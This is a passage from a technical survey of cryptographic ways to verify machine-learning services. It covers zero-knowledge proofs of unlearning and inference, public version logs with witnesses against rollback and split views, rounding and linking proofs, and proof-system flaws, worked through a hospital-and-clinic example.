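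The two kinds of proof can therefore be present or absent in any combination:

| Proof of unlearning | Proof that the newest model answered | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The answer came from a model that went through the agreed unlearning, provided that both proofs are about the same weights. |
| yes | no | An unlearned model exists, but any model may have given the answer. |
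| no | yes | The answer came from the newest committed model, which may still depend on the deleted record. |
| no | no | Nothing beyond what the company says. |

The hospital and the clinic may each ask for only the proof that interests them, and then neither would notice if the two proofs were about different models.

### A definition that includes serving

Weng and colleagues consider a server that unlearns a record from one copy of a model and answers from another. To guard against this, they require evidence at three points. Before the deletion, the server must show that the model in service learned from the record, since otherwise it could run the unlearning on a decoy model. It must then show that it ran the unlearning correctly, and afterwards that new answers come from the resulting model.

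One system uses trusted hardware instead of SNARKs, running training, SISA unlearning and prediction in an enclave, an isolated part of an Intel chip. The training data and saved models don't fit in the enclave, so they stay in ordinary storage that the server controls. To stop the server from bringing back an old model, the enclave gives each saved model a fresh random number, stores that number inside the enclave and includes it in the model's hash. When the enclave deletes a record, it erases the numbers of every saved model that the record influenced. The server may still have those models, but they no longer pass the enclave's check.

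Users cannot check a signature for every prediction, so Weng and colleagues add a second enclave that monitors the first and logs any incorrect answers. The second enclave can only log requests that reach it, so a user would still need to check that the server sent their request through the enclave and not to another machine.

The experiments used a small network with two fully connected layers and one shard of 56,073 shopping records. The extra bookkeeping took about 3 megabytes. The network was 95.14% accurate, and deleting one record hardly changed that. But the enclave had only about 94 megabytes of memory and no graphics processor, and Weng and colleagues leave larger networks on specialised hardware to future work.

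### The cost of proving unlearning

Eisenhofer and colleagues first tested their protocol on linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. They trained the model with three passes over 100 records of ten features each, then deleted ten records. The server had 256 gigabytes of memory.

| Unlearning method | Constraints | Proving time | Verifying time |
|---|---|---|---|
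| Retraining | 8.1 million | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting stored changes | 0.6 million | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Training in reverse | 0.9 million | 53 s | 20 s |

Subtracting the stored changes takes longer to prove than training in reverse, even though it needs fewer constraints. The proof has to hash all the stored changes to show that they are genuine, and its constraints contain more nonzero coefficients. With either method, the server also has to prove the original training, which took another four and a half minutes. Proving that a record is in the deleted set took less than a second.

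Training proofs take more computation for neural networks. The proof for a network with two hidden neurons took 9 minutes 50 seconds. With four hidden neurons, it needed 42 million constraints and took 24 minutes.

zkCNN proved an answer from a network with 15 million weights in 88.3 seconds, while this linear regression has only eleven weights. Training takes more work to prove relative to the model's size, mainly because it requires a pass and an update of every weight for each batch, while an answer requires one pass through the network. The regression made 300 updates, so its 8 million constraints come to about 27,000 per update. Training in reverse needed only 30 updates, at about 31,000 constraints each, so the total number of constraints depends mostly on the number of updates.

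Each update also needs many constraints for its size, roughly 2,400 per weight in the regression and 2,900 in the larger network (if every neuron has a bias weight). Rounding probably accounts for most of this. A finished network can run on 8-bit integers, but many training updates are smaller than one 8-bit step, so the weights need more digits and the proof has to round after each multiplication. At this rate, one update of a network with 15 million weights would take about 40 billion constraints, and its training would need many thousands of updates.

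Part of the gap arises because Eisenhofer and colleagues used a general-purpose proof system, whereas zkCNN has protocols made for convolutions. They suggest that newer training proofs based on sumcheck could replace their SNARK. They also note that a server could prove only the unlearning if its users trusted the original training, as they might in a medical study that collects its data once.

### zkUnlearner: a mask instead of a shrinking dataset

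When the server deletes records in Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, the dataset shrinks, which changes the constraints for retraining. Compiling these constraints took up to 49 minutes, much longer than the proof itself, and some SNARKs would also need a new trusted setup. The changing constraints also reveal how many records the server deleted.

Wang and colleagues keep the dataset fixed and give every record a secret bit, 1 if the model may use the record and 0 if not. Training multiplies each record's contribution by its bit. With the records 2, 9 and 4 and the mask (1, 0, 1), the average is (2 + 0 + 4)/2 = 3, as in round 2 of the example. The next mask must be the logical AND of the old mask and any new one, so a 0 stays 0 and the record cannot return. A mask can also remove single features, such as the pixels that show a face. Masking added 1.6% to the constraints for a linear regression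 and 0.17% for a small network.

A *verifiable random function* chooses the batches to prevent forging. It produces random-looking numbers with a proof that the server did not pick them. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' experiments with the earlier protocol, each update used one record, and a seed in the public parameters fixed the randomness. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the earlier protocol works only if every update uses the whole dataset. But a server allowed to choose the seed could try many until it found a convenient one.

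Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because the copy keeps having the same effect. Wang and colleagues can detect such copies by comparing the updates each record causes, but they leave open what to do about them, because a copy may belong to someone who wants it to stay.

Their prover takes 0.37 seconds for a linear regression with four features and 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The proofs are 192 bytes long and take 0.2 seconds to check. These times are for a single update on 50 records. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of updates, so 1,000 updates of the small network would take about 16 minutes.

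### ZK-APEX: no training inside the proof

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) avoids proving any training, and its model provider checks proofs instead of producing them. The provider has sent its model to many phones, and each phone has adapted the model to its owner's private data. When the provider has to remove some of its original training records, each phone must prove to the provider that it has updated its copy, without revealing the adapted weights.

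The provider works out which weights contribute most to the unwanted records and publishes a list of weights to set to zero. Setting them to zero also damages what the phone has learned about its owner, so the phone adjusts its other weights to compensate. Suppose a model has the weights 3 and 5, and changing them by u and v harms the owner's results by u² + uv + v². Setting the first weight to zero means u = −3. The harm is then smallest when u + 2v = 0, so v = 1.5 and the new weights are 0 and 6.5. Because no other value of v satisfies this linear equation, the proof only has to show that −3 + 2 · 1.5 = 0, not how the phone found 1.5.

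The main test used ViT-B/16, a large image classifier, and a request to forget 33,600 images. Accuracy on those images fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost the same as after full retraining. Setting the weights to zero lowered accuracy on the owner's own images from 81.0% to 74.3%, and the adjustment brought it back to 80.9%. One proof took two hours and 0.7 gigabytes of memory to produce. It was 401.5 megabytes long and took ten minutes to check. Maheri and colleagues estimated, by scaling up from much smaller circuits, that a proof of full retraining would take 25 million hours, or about 2,900 years.

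The savings come with a weaker guarantee. The proof shows that the phone zeroed the listed weights and made the right adjustment, but only experiments can show whether the model has forgotten the images.

Maheri and colleagues also acknowledge that a phone may keep its old weights. They require all later answers to refer to the new commitment, so that only the unlearned model is in use. The unlearning proof cannot enforce this rule by itself, so the phone would have to supply a proof of inference with its answers, as they suggest.

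### Copies that the server keeps

Even a company that supplies both kinds of proof could still keep the old model and the hospital's images. It couldn't use the old model to answer a clinic that demanded proofs, but it could sell the model or use it for customers who didn't ask for any. It could also have the old model label new images and train the current model on those labels. The proofs would pass because the new images aren't in the deleted set, but the current model would regain some of what the old one had learned from the hospital's images.

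Weng and colleagues' definition of unlearning does not cover copies of the data that the server keeps, and Eisenhofer and colleagues describe secure erasure as a difficult problem in its own right. In *FHorgEt*, Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026) argue that a definition has to address such copies. They say users' data should stay confidential throughout training, inference and unlearning, so that the server never has a readable copy to keep.

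They combine two techniques to do this. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result without learning any of the numbers. *Secure multi-party computation* divides a calculation among several servers so that none of them sees the data. In a simple version, two servers hold the number 7 as 50 and 54, which add up to 7 modulo 97. Each share alone could belong to any number. If the server holding 54 destroys it, the other can keep the 50 forever without being able to recover the 7.

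In FHorgEt, a group of servers handles training, unlearning and inference together. The data are safe as long as at least one server is honest and the others follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from it. Balbás and colleagues say that standard techniques can extend this protection to servers that don't follow the protocol.

They also report that their system adds no significant overhead to training under homomorphic encryption, but that kind of training is already very slow. Azogagh, Birba and colleagues (2025) say the heavy computation it requires is the main reason so few researchers have tried it. Their own system, *Oblivious Extremely Randomized Trees*, trains and unlearns on encrypted data, but its models are decision trees, which are much simpler than convolutional networks.

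The remedy also works only if the data are encrypted before the provider receives them. The clinic's provider received the hospital's images unencrypted, and encrypting them now would not remove any copies it has already made.

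## How can a user tell that the proved model is the latest one?

A proof of inference doesn't expire, and the company that serves the clinic can still prove new answers against the commitment it published before March. The clinic therefore also needs evidence that this commitment is the newest one, but it has to get that evidence from a company that may want to hide the newer version.

### Rollback and freeze

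Software updates have the same weakness. An old version of a program still carries its developer's genuine signature, so an attacker who cannot forge signatures can hand out that version with its known security holes. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a design for protecting update systems, describes two such attacks. In a *rollback* attack, the attacker supplies files older than those the user has seen. In an *indefinite freeze* attack, the attacker keeps supplying files the user has seen, so the user never learns of newer ones.

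A rollback happens when the clinic knows about the March version but the company answers from an earlier one. The clinic can prevent this by storing the highest version number it has accepted and refusing anything lower. Programmers can get even this simple rule wrong. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in go-tuf, a program that implements The Update Framework. The program compared each new version number with zero instead of the last accepted number, so the check always passed.

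If the clinic never hears of the May correction, that is a freeze. An expiry date lets the clinic detect it, which remembering version numbers does not. In The Update Framework, an automated process regularly signs a dated statement that identifies the latest files. An attacker can still block updates, but the user will notice that they can't get a recent statement.

Tools for signing models don't yet offer this protection. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes that servers check a model's hash or signature before they load it. He points out that a signature check alone accepts any model the right party ever signed, including an older one, and he leaves freshness as an open question. If the operator specifies the exact hash, the check also detects when a server loads an old copy by accident. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model during the download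 added less than 0.1% to the time.

Both designs assume that whoever decides which version is current is honest. The clinic cannot assume this about the company, which could keep signing the statement "version 3 is the latest" with a new date every morning. The clinic needs a record that other people can also see.

### A public log of versions

The company can publish its commitments in a *version log*, a public list to which it can add entries but from which it can never remove any. The log's operator arranges the entries in pairs in a Merkle tree, whose final hash is called the root. Suppose that version 3 is the model from before March, version 4 is the March model and version 5 is the May correction. If H is the hash function and h₁ to h₅ are the hashes of the entries, the roots after March and after May are

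root₄ = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)) and root₅ = H(root₄, h₅).

The operator regularly signs a *checkpoint*, a short summary with the number of entries, the root and the date. An *inclusion proof* then shows that an entry is in the log. For version 4, the operator supplies h₃ and H(h₁, h₂). Anyone who has h₄ can use them to recompute root₄. Both hashes are to the left of version 4's branch, so version 4 must be the last entry. In a log with 1,000 versions, such a proof needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

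A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log extends an older one. Someone who has root₄ needs only h₅ to recompute root₅. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries, the recomputed root would not match the operator's new root.

An entry should cover everything that affects an answer, including the architecture and how the software prepares each scan. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes something similar for language models. The proposed system would bind a date to hashes of the weights, the serving code, the sampling settings and the provider's rules for steering answers. It would also record every change to those rules in a tamper-evident log.

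The entry should also identify the accuracy certificate and the proof of unlearning for that version. Otherwise, the company could show a certificate for one version and answer from another. The Update Framework calls this kind of deception a mix-and-match attack, in which the attacker combines files that were never in the repository at the same time.

### What the clinic checks

With each answer, the company sends the version number, a proof of inference, an inclusion proof and a recent checkpoint. The clinic then takes four steps:

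1. It checks the signature and date on the checkpoint, and rejects a checkpoint older than a set limit, such as 24 hours.
2. It checks that the log extends the one it saw last time.
3. It checks that the version is the last entry in the log.
4. It checks the proof of inference against the commitment in that entry.

Suppose the company keeps using version 3 after March. If it sends a current checkpoint, the clinic sees that version 3 is not the last entry. If it sends one from before March, the clinic sees that the date is too old. The company also cannot prove version 3's answers against version 4's commitment, unless both versions give the same answer.

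Even with the age limit, the company can send the last checkpoint from before the update and continue to answer from version 3 for up to 24 hours after it publishes version 4. A one-hour limit would shorten that period, but the clinic would then have to reject honest answers whenever the log was unavailable for more than an hour.

### Different logs for different users

A dishonest company that runs its own log could keep two copies and show them to different users, which is called a *split view*. It could show the hospital a log that ends with version 4, which no longer uses the hospital's images, and the clinic a log that ends with version 3 and has today's date. Neither copy ever loses an entry, so both pass every consistency check.

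The hospital and the clinic could expose the company by comparing roots. In a draft standard for logs of website certificates, Laurie describes this as an efficient way to detect a log that shows different things to different people. But the hospital and the clinic may not know of each other, and the company has no reason to introduce them. In slides for a 2024 cryptography conference, transparency.dev argues that such informal comparison doesn't work against a compromised system and recommends *witnesses* instead.

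A witness is an independent organisation that adds its signature to checkpoints. Under the *tlog witness* specification, the log's operator sends the witness each new checkpoint with a consistency proof. The witness compares the new checkpoint with the latest one it has recorded, and returns a dated signature only if the new log extends the old one. It needs to store only one checkpoint per log. Users who follow the related *tlog cosignature* specification can require signatures from several witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

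Suppose a witness has signed root₄, which the company needed for the hospital. If the company then asks for a new signature on the three-entry log for the clinic, the witness refuses because that log is shorter than the one it has already signed. The company could add a false fourth entry to the clinic's copy, but the witness would refuse that too, because the new log doesn't extend the one with root₄.

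Witnesses also make the date more trustworthy, since the company can write any date it likes. Sigsum's *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from a project that develops such logs, warns that people who monitor the log are open to attack if no one has at least roughly verified a checkpoint's time.

One witness is not enough. According to a message on Sigsum's mailing list, a witness's first signature on a log means little because the witness has nothing to compare the log with. Its later signatures show only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness. If two users rely on completely different witnesses, the operator could show each group of witnesses a different log without anyone noticing, according to another message on the list.

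Users therefore need witnesses in common. If there are n witnesses and every user requires signatures from k of them, any two users share at least 2k − n. Honest witnesses refuse to sign both logs, so a split view is impossible if fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest. With five witnesses and k = 4, any two users share at least three, so two dishonest witnesses are not enough to create a split view. With k = 3, they may share only one, and a single dishonest witness could be enough. However, a higher k allows fewer witnesses to be offline, and with k = 4 the clinic cannot get a valid checkpoint if two witnesses are offline.

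### Which parts already exist

Logs of website certificates have worked in much this way for years. *RFC 9162* (RFC Editor, 2021) sets out version 2.0 of the standard, with signed roots, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. Similar logs record messaging users' encryption keys. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention that Meta announced such a system for WhatsApp, in which a third party does the checking.

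Model signing is also in use. The Open Source Security Foundation published version 1.0 of its specification in April 2025. According to Kliukovkin, Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but operators who download models still have to arrange the checks themselves. Version logs for models are at an earlier stage. *Atlas* (2025), a research proposal, describes an append-only log with the correct hashes of a producer's models and of the service provider's system components.

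Proofs of inference are the least developed part commercially. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product. It attributes this to the computation needed to prove the largest models' answers. The clinic's classifier is much smaller, but proving one of its answers could still take more than an hour.

The full combination of a version log, witnesses and proofs of inference is therefore a design made from known parts, and the clinic could not buy it today. In the nearest published protocol, ZK-APEX, phones must refer to the new commitment in every later prediction, which Maheri and colleagues call "verifiable use". ZK-APEX doesn't need a public log, because the provider that checks the predictions also accepted the unlearning proof and so knows which commitment is the newest. The clinic played no part in the hospital's request, so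 it has to learn the newest commitment from someone else.

### Joining the log to a proof of unlearning

In Eisenhofer and colleagues' unlearning protocol, the server publishes a hash of the model after every round of training or unlearning. Each round can serve as an entry in the version log, so the clinic can check each proof of inference against the newest hash.

In the earlier averaging example, a dishonest server kept answering with the weight 5 from round 1. Under the joined protocol, it can prove the answer 5 only against the hash from round 1, which is no longer the last entry. The record's deletion can come before the newest round, because the proof for every round after the deletion shows that the record has not returned.

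Somebody must still check each round's proof, and the witnesses could do this before they sign a checkpoint. The clinic would then know from their signatures that the log is consistent and that each round followed the agreed procedure.

A practical obstacle is that proofs of training and proofs of inference may not describe the weights in the same way. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that the two often come from incompatible systems with different quantisation methods. It advises that each step take the previous step's commitments as input and verify them, rather than using one giant proof, which would require the company to prove the training again for every answer.

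Eisenhofer and colleagues store weights as fixed-precision numbers and hash them with Poseidon in the field of the elliptic-curve group ristretto255. Kang and colleagues' inference proofs also use Poseidon, but with 8-bit weights and a different prime. The two hashes of the same model would therefore not match, and the company would need a *linking proof* to show that both come from that model.

The main task of this proof is to check the rounding. Suppose that the training proof stores the weight 0.3 as 1,229, which is 0.3 · 4,096 rounded to a whole number. The inference proof uses steps of 1/20 with 128 standing for zero, so the same weight becomes 134. The linking proof shows that

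20 · 1,229 + 2,048 = 4,096 · (134 − 128) + r, with r between 0 and 4,095.

Here r is 2,052, so the equation holds. If the company had used 135 instead, r would have to be −2,044, which is outside the range. Checking the ranges takes 12 bits for r and eight for the rounded weight, or about 20 constraints per weight. A network with 15 million weights would need 300 million constraints, about seven times as many as the largest circuit that Eisenhofer and colleagues proved. If proving time grows in proportion, the proof would take about three hours.

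The linking proof must also recompute both hashes. Because the primes differ, recomputing them requires simulating one field's arithmetic inside the other, which takes many more constraints per operation. But the company needs only one linking proof per version. The log entry can then list both commitments, and the clinic uses the inference commitment.

A company can avoid this work by choosing compatible proof systems from the start. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* cites ZKAudit as evidence that this is feasible, because ZKAudit's proofs of training and inference can be linked directly.

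Rounding can also cancel the unlearning. For example, if the procedure moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, both values round to 134. An approximate method that changes the weights only slightly could leave the 8-bit network unchanged, even though the unlearning proof and the linking proof are both valid. Comparing the rounded weights before and after would reveal this.

### "Latest" means latest published

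No cryptographic proof can show that an unpublished model doesn't exist. If the company trained a sixth version and kept it private, the log would still end with version 5, and the clinic's four checks would all pass.

Deadlines can reduce this problem when somebody outside the company has asked for the change. For instance, a contract could require the company to complete a deletion within 30 days. If no round has added the hospital's images to the deleted set by then, the hospital can use the public log as evidence against the company. But if the company discovers an error itself, nobody outside knows that a new version is due.

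The opposite deception is to publish the old weights again under a new commitment, so that the log appears to show an update. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) provides zero-knowledge proofs about the difference between two committed models. They can show, for example, that at most a certain number of weights changed, without revealing which ones. An auditor could use this to confirm that an update was small. But these proofs only set an upper limit on the change, so they can't rule out that the weights stayed the same.

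After an announced update, the clinic can resend old scans to check whether the model has changed. If all the scores are identical to the last digit, the company is almost certainly still using the old weights. Zhou and colleagues note that a customer without reference weights can detect only drift, but a lack of drift is informative here because the clinic expects the update to cause some. The company could defeat the test by changing a few weights slightly. A proof of unlearning is stronger evidence because it shows that the new weights came from the agreed procedure.

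### When the old and new models agree

A proof of inference shows that a model gives a particular output for an input, but it doesn't show how the company originally obtained that output. If the clinic checks only some answers, the company can answer every query with the old model, as it could with the cheaper substitute described earlier, and run the new model only when it has to produce a proof. That proof is valid whenever the two models give the same output.

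Suppose that they give different findings on 2% of scans and that the clinic checks a random 5% of the answers. The chance that any one answer is both wrong and checked is 0.02 · 0.05 = 0.001. The chance of catching the company at least once in 3,000 answers is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

That takes about 150 proofs, or eleven days of proving for a ResNet-50 with ZKTorch. The number of answers needed depends heavily on how often the models differ:

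| Scans on which the models differ | Answers needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 12,000 |
| 2% | about 3,000 |
| 20% | about 300 |
| 100% | 59 |

Removing a single hospital's images may change very few findings, so the top rows are the realistic ones for a company that returns only labels. If the company returns the full list of scores, the scores will differ on nearly every scan, and the clinic has a 95% chance of catching the company within 59 answers, with about three proofs.

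The company may not want to reveal the scores, since they contain more information about its model than a label does, but it can commit to them instead. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing language models, the provider sends a commitment to the model's raw scores with each answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and asks for a proof. Storing the scores takes about one kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.

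Schemes that check random parts of a computation have a related weakness. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* defines soundness relative to a chosen set of other models and a chosen distribution of queries. Two successive versions of the clinic's classifier could be much more alike than the models in the paper's experiments, so those experiments don't show how well the scheme would distinguish them.

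When the old and new models agree, the clinic receives the same finding from either. The hospital is worse off, because the company is still using a model trained on the hospital's images.

### Updates in progress

The company may publish a new version while it is processing a scan. If the scan arrives at 10:00 and the company publishes version 5 at 10:01, an honest answer from version 4 sent at 10:02 would fail a test that accepts only the newest version. The clinic can solve this by sending its latest checkpoint with the scan. It then accepts an answer from the latest version in that checkpoint or from any later version.

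Some proofs arrive long after the answer. In Song's FlashProve-Next, for example, a separate process makes the proof in the background once the answer is complete. The company should therefore sign each answer together with the version number and checkpoint when it sends the answer, so that it cannot choose a convenient version afterwards. It must also keep the old weights until it has finished all the proofs that depend on them.

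Companies often introduce a new version gradually, sending it perhaps 5% of requests at first. If only the last log entry counts, the clinic would reject the answers to the other 95%. A log entry could instead permit both versions 4 and 5 until a fixed date. Without that date, the company could extend the transition forever. If the company made version 5 because of a deletion request, the hospital has to accept that version 4 will stay in use until then.

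Large models also take time to load. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server took about 39 minutes to download a 140-gigabyte model and give its first answer, compared with 40 seconds for a 2-gigabyte model. The company should therefore load the new version on its servers before it publishes the entry.

A company may have good reason to return to an older model if the new one turns out to be faulty. MITRE's *MID 030*, a guide to preventing rollback in device firmware, warns that strict protection can stop a user from returning to the last version that worked. A version log can allow this if the company adds the older weights as a new entry, which raises the version number and lets everyone see the reversal. But if the older model still depends on deleted records, the company would have to repeat the unlearning first. Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol enforces this, because a round that simply restores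 an old model has no valid proof.

Updates can also arrive faster than the company can prove them. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) write that a production service may have to verify dozens of model variants a day, and that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. They propose hashing on graphics processors and rehashing only the parts that changed. Partial rehashing saves time after small adjustments but saves little after full retraining, which changes almost every weight. The proofs take much longer than the hashes. At three hours per linking proof, one machine could handle only eight versions a day.

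The company can combine many deletion requests in one round to reduce the number of versions. It can also prove several rounds at once on different machines, because each proof in Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol needs the previous round's hashes but not the previous proof. More machines let the company keep up with frequent updates, but each new version still has to wait for its own proof.

During that wait, the company can keep serving the last version with a complete proof, or switch to the newer one and supply the proof later. For a deletion request, switching immediately is usually better because it takes the old model out of use sooner. The log entry for the new version should then include an "unproved" label and a deadline for the proof, so that the clinic can reject the version if the proof doesn't arrive in time.

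## What can be wrong even when the proof is valid?

Even if the clinic has a valid proof for every scan and has checked each proof against the newest entry in the version log, it can receive a wrong finding, or one from a worse model than it is paying for. The fault may lie in the steps around the proved computation, in the committed weights, in the proof software, or in the mathematics that makes the commitment binding.

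### The rounded network

The company proves the answers of a quantised network, and rounding can change an answer. In the earlier example, 8-bit weights turned −0.42 into −0.40 and left 0.3 unchanged. Suppose the network reports a finding when its score, 0.3a − 0.42b, is positive. If a = 4 and b = 2.9, the score is −0.018 with the trained weights and 0.04 with the rounded ones, so only the rounded network reports the finding.

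Rounding lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points in the tests of ZKML and Mystique, but this is a net change. If rounding makes 42 out of 10,000 answers wrong and corrects 40 others, accuracy falls by only 0.02 points even though 82 answers changed. A clinic that tested the unrounded network should therefore ask both how far accuracy fell and how many findings changed.

The simplest remedy is to run all accuracy tests on the rounded network, since the company already has to commit to that network and serve its answers. FlashProve-Next avoids the problem by checking the floating-point model directly.

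### Steps before and after the network

An X-ray image is usually larger than the picture a classifier reads, so software first crops and shrinks it. After the network runs, other software turns its scores into a list of findings. The relation y = A(W, x) covers neither step. If the company's software cuts off part of a lung, the proof for the cropped picture is still valid. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the same problem affects language models, where the parts outside the proof vary from system to system.

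The company can easily let the clinic check these steps too by publishing them. The clinic has the original scan, so it can compute x itself and check the proof against that x. If it receives the scores, it can also apply the published thresholds. Both sides' software must produce exactly the same results, so the published steps should use whole-number arithmetic with a fixed rounding rule.

Any steps the company wants to keep secret must go inside the proof. Comparing 14 scores with secret thresholds takes fewer than 400 constraints (about 28 per comparison). Shrinking a 1,792 × 1,792 scan to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels takes about 0.75 million constraints, or 15 per output pixel, mostly for the rounding. Both totals are small compared with the millions of constraints in one convolution layer. A second network that finds the lungs before the first one processes them would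 add far more.

A language model's word choices are also partly random, so a provider could rerun the model until it gets an answer it likes. In the setting that Gong and colleagues describe, a public seed committed in advance prevents this by fixing the random choices.

### A poor model behind a sound commitment

A valid proof doesn't show that the committed weights are good. It also doesn't tie them to an external reference model, as Gong and colleagues stress, so the clinic cannot tell from C whether they belong to the model the company advertises. An auditor with access to the weights could compare them with those of the model the company tested and then sign the commitment.

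A company that keeps its network's weights secret can supply a proof of accuracy like zkCNN's, which shows the committed network's score on a set of labelled images. That score is a fair estimate of accuracy on new scans only if the test images are independent of the model. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a network, each with a true accuracy of 80% and with unrelated errors, and tests them all on the same 100 images. By chance, the best version will probably score about 89%. If the company commits to that version, its proof of the 89% score will be valid, but the model will still be right on only 80% of new scans.

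Luck and colleagues showed that certified models can fail even on fresh data from the same source as the test set. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They judged that zkCNN's proof of accuracy would be vulnerable if it used a public test set, and that Kang and colleagues' scheme is resistant. The cryptography in these schemes works as designed, but it certifies a score on one fixed set of images.

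The remedy is to do things in a particular order:

1. The company commits to its weights and its training data.
2. The auditor draws new labelled scans that the company has never seen.
3. The company proves its score on them.

If the company sees the scans during the audit, the auditor cannot use them to test the next version. Luck and colleagues therefore conclude that auditors need a continuing supply of fresh data. Supplying that data may be the largest cost of certification in medicine, where a specialist has to label every image.

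The clinic already has such a supply, because any scan it takes after the company commits to a version is new to that version. Once doctors have confirmed the diagnosis, the clinic can compare it with the company's proved answer and measure the model's accuracy itself, without any further proof. It has to count every confirmed case, because counting only suspicious results would make the model look worse than it is.

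Accuracy is also a better basis for a contract than model size. Gong and colleagues show that a model's declared size need not reflect the computation done to produce its answers. A customer who pays for a large model should therefore have an auditor inspect the weights, or pay according to measured accuracy.

### Limits on an update

Repeating a full audit for every small correction would be expensive. The fine-tuning integrity proofs that Shang and colleagues propose offer a partial substitute. Suppose that an auditor has approved version 4 and the company describes version 5 as a minor adjustment. The company proves this relation:

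- Public: the old commitment C₀, the new commitment C* and a limit.
- Secret: the old weights W₀, the new weights W*, and the randomness in both commitments.
- Claim: C₀ commits to W₀, C* commits to W*, and the difference Δ = W* − W₀ is within the limit.

The auditor sets the limit, which can apply to the number of weights that changed, the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), or the rank of Δ. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of matrices, each a column multiplied by a row, that add up to it. LoRA, a popular way of adapting language models, produces low-rank changes.

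For example, if Δ has rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), it is the column (2, 3) times the row (1, 2). As a polynomial, it factors in the same way:

2 + 4Y + 3X + 6XY = (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y).

The company commits to the weights and the factors, and the verifier then picks random values, say X = 5 and Y = 10. Both sides of the equation equal 357. If the last entry of Δ were 7, the left side would be 407 and the proof would fail. The equation must hold exactly, so a company that rounds its weights after applying a low-rank change may no longer be able to prove the limit.

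For GPT-2 with a rank-8 adjustment, the proof took 6.2 minutes to make and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of differences. The prototype only simulates its polynomial commitments, so a real system's times could be quite different.

The test for the overall size of the change can pass updates that are too large. The verifier picks 40 random patterns of plus and minus signs, and the company adds up the weight changes using the signs in each pattern. The proof passes if no total exceeds a threshold. The paper's formula sets this threshold at about 4.4 times the permitted size. At that threshold, the test would reject an update 1.5 times the permitted size only about 13% of the time, yet the paper reports that it rejected 498 of 500 such updates. The code may use a stricter threshold than the text, and an auditor would have to check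 this before relying on the test. The tests for rank and for the number of changed weights don't have this problem and rejected every violation in 500 trials each.

Even a correct limit does little to constrain the network's behaviour, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge. A weight change of size ε moves the output by at most L · ε, where L measures how strongly the output reacts to the weights, but L can be large. Altering one weight in the last layer can flip a finding. The method also doesn't help with the March retraining, which changed nearly every weight, so that version needs a new audit.

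### Missing constraints

Soundness applies only to the equations the programmers wrote. If they forgot one, a dishonest company can prove a false answer without breaking any cryptography.

Omitting one range check from ZEN's rescaling step would let the company prove a false output. In the earlier example, the constraint was 316 + 80 = 320 + 8y + r, where y is the output and the remainder r must lie between 0 and 7. The only solution is y = 9 and r = 4. Without the range check on r, the company could claim an output of 200 with a remainder of −1,524, and the equation would still hold.

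Ordinary testing doesn't reveal such a mistake, because honest computations pass with or without the missing constraint. Developers also have to test with false values. They can change one weight, intermediate value or output at a time and confirm that the verifier rejects the result. This test would catch the fault in the refactored zkLLM code, whose proofs still passed after the weights had changed. They can also use software that searches for a second solution to the equations, since the input and the weights should determine every output.

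An auditor can do both only if the company publishes the circuit. In most of these systems the architecture is already public, so publishing the circuit reveals little more. The auditor should also confirm that the clinic's verification key belongs to that circuit, because with a key for a circuit that is missing constraints, the clinic would accept false answers.

### Hashed challenges in GKR proofs

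A proof system can also fail even when its circuit is complete. The usual security argument for the Fiat–Shamir method treats the hash function as perfectly random. Cryptographers had long known of protocols for which this argument does not hold, but they had designed those protocols to fail.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a flaw in a standard type of proof based on GKR. They showed that, whichever hash function the system uses, there is a circuit for which a cheating prover can get a false statement accepted. They also showed that any circuit has a counterpart that computes the same function but allows false proofs. The flaw arises because a circuit can be complex enough to compute the hash itself, so the challenges can be predicted inside the computation.

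The result applies to GKR systems with hashed challenges, which would include zkCNN if a provider turned its proofs into single messages. It doesn't affect a session in which the clinic sends its own random challenges. The company also can't use it to forge proofs for an ordinary convolutional network, because the cheating prover needs a specially built circuit. The danger is greatest when the prover designs the circuit and nobody else inspects it.

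One fix is to choose a hash that takes more successive steps than the circuit has layers, so the circuit cannot compute it. It would also help the clinic if an auditor or a standards body fixed the circuit, leaving the company to choose only the weights.

### If elliptic curves fail

zkCNN's public code, according to TAMUCrypto, builds its commitments on an elliptic curve called BLS12-381. An elliptic curve provides a set of points that a computer can add together. In simplified form, a commitment to two weights is

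C = w₁ · G₁ + w₂ · G₂ + r · H,

where G₁, G₂ and H are public points and r is random. The commitment is binding because nobody can work out how these points are related.

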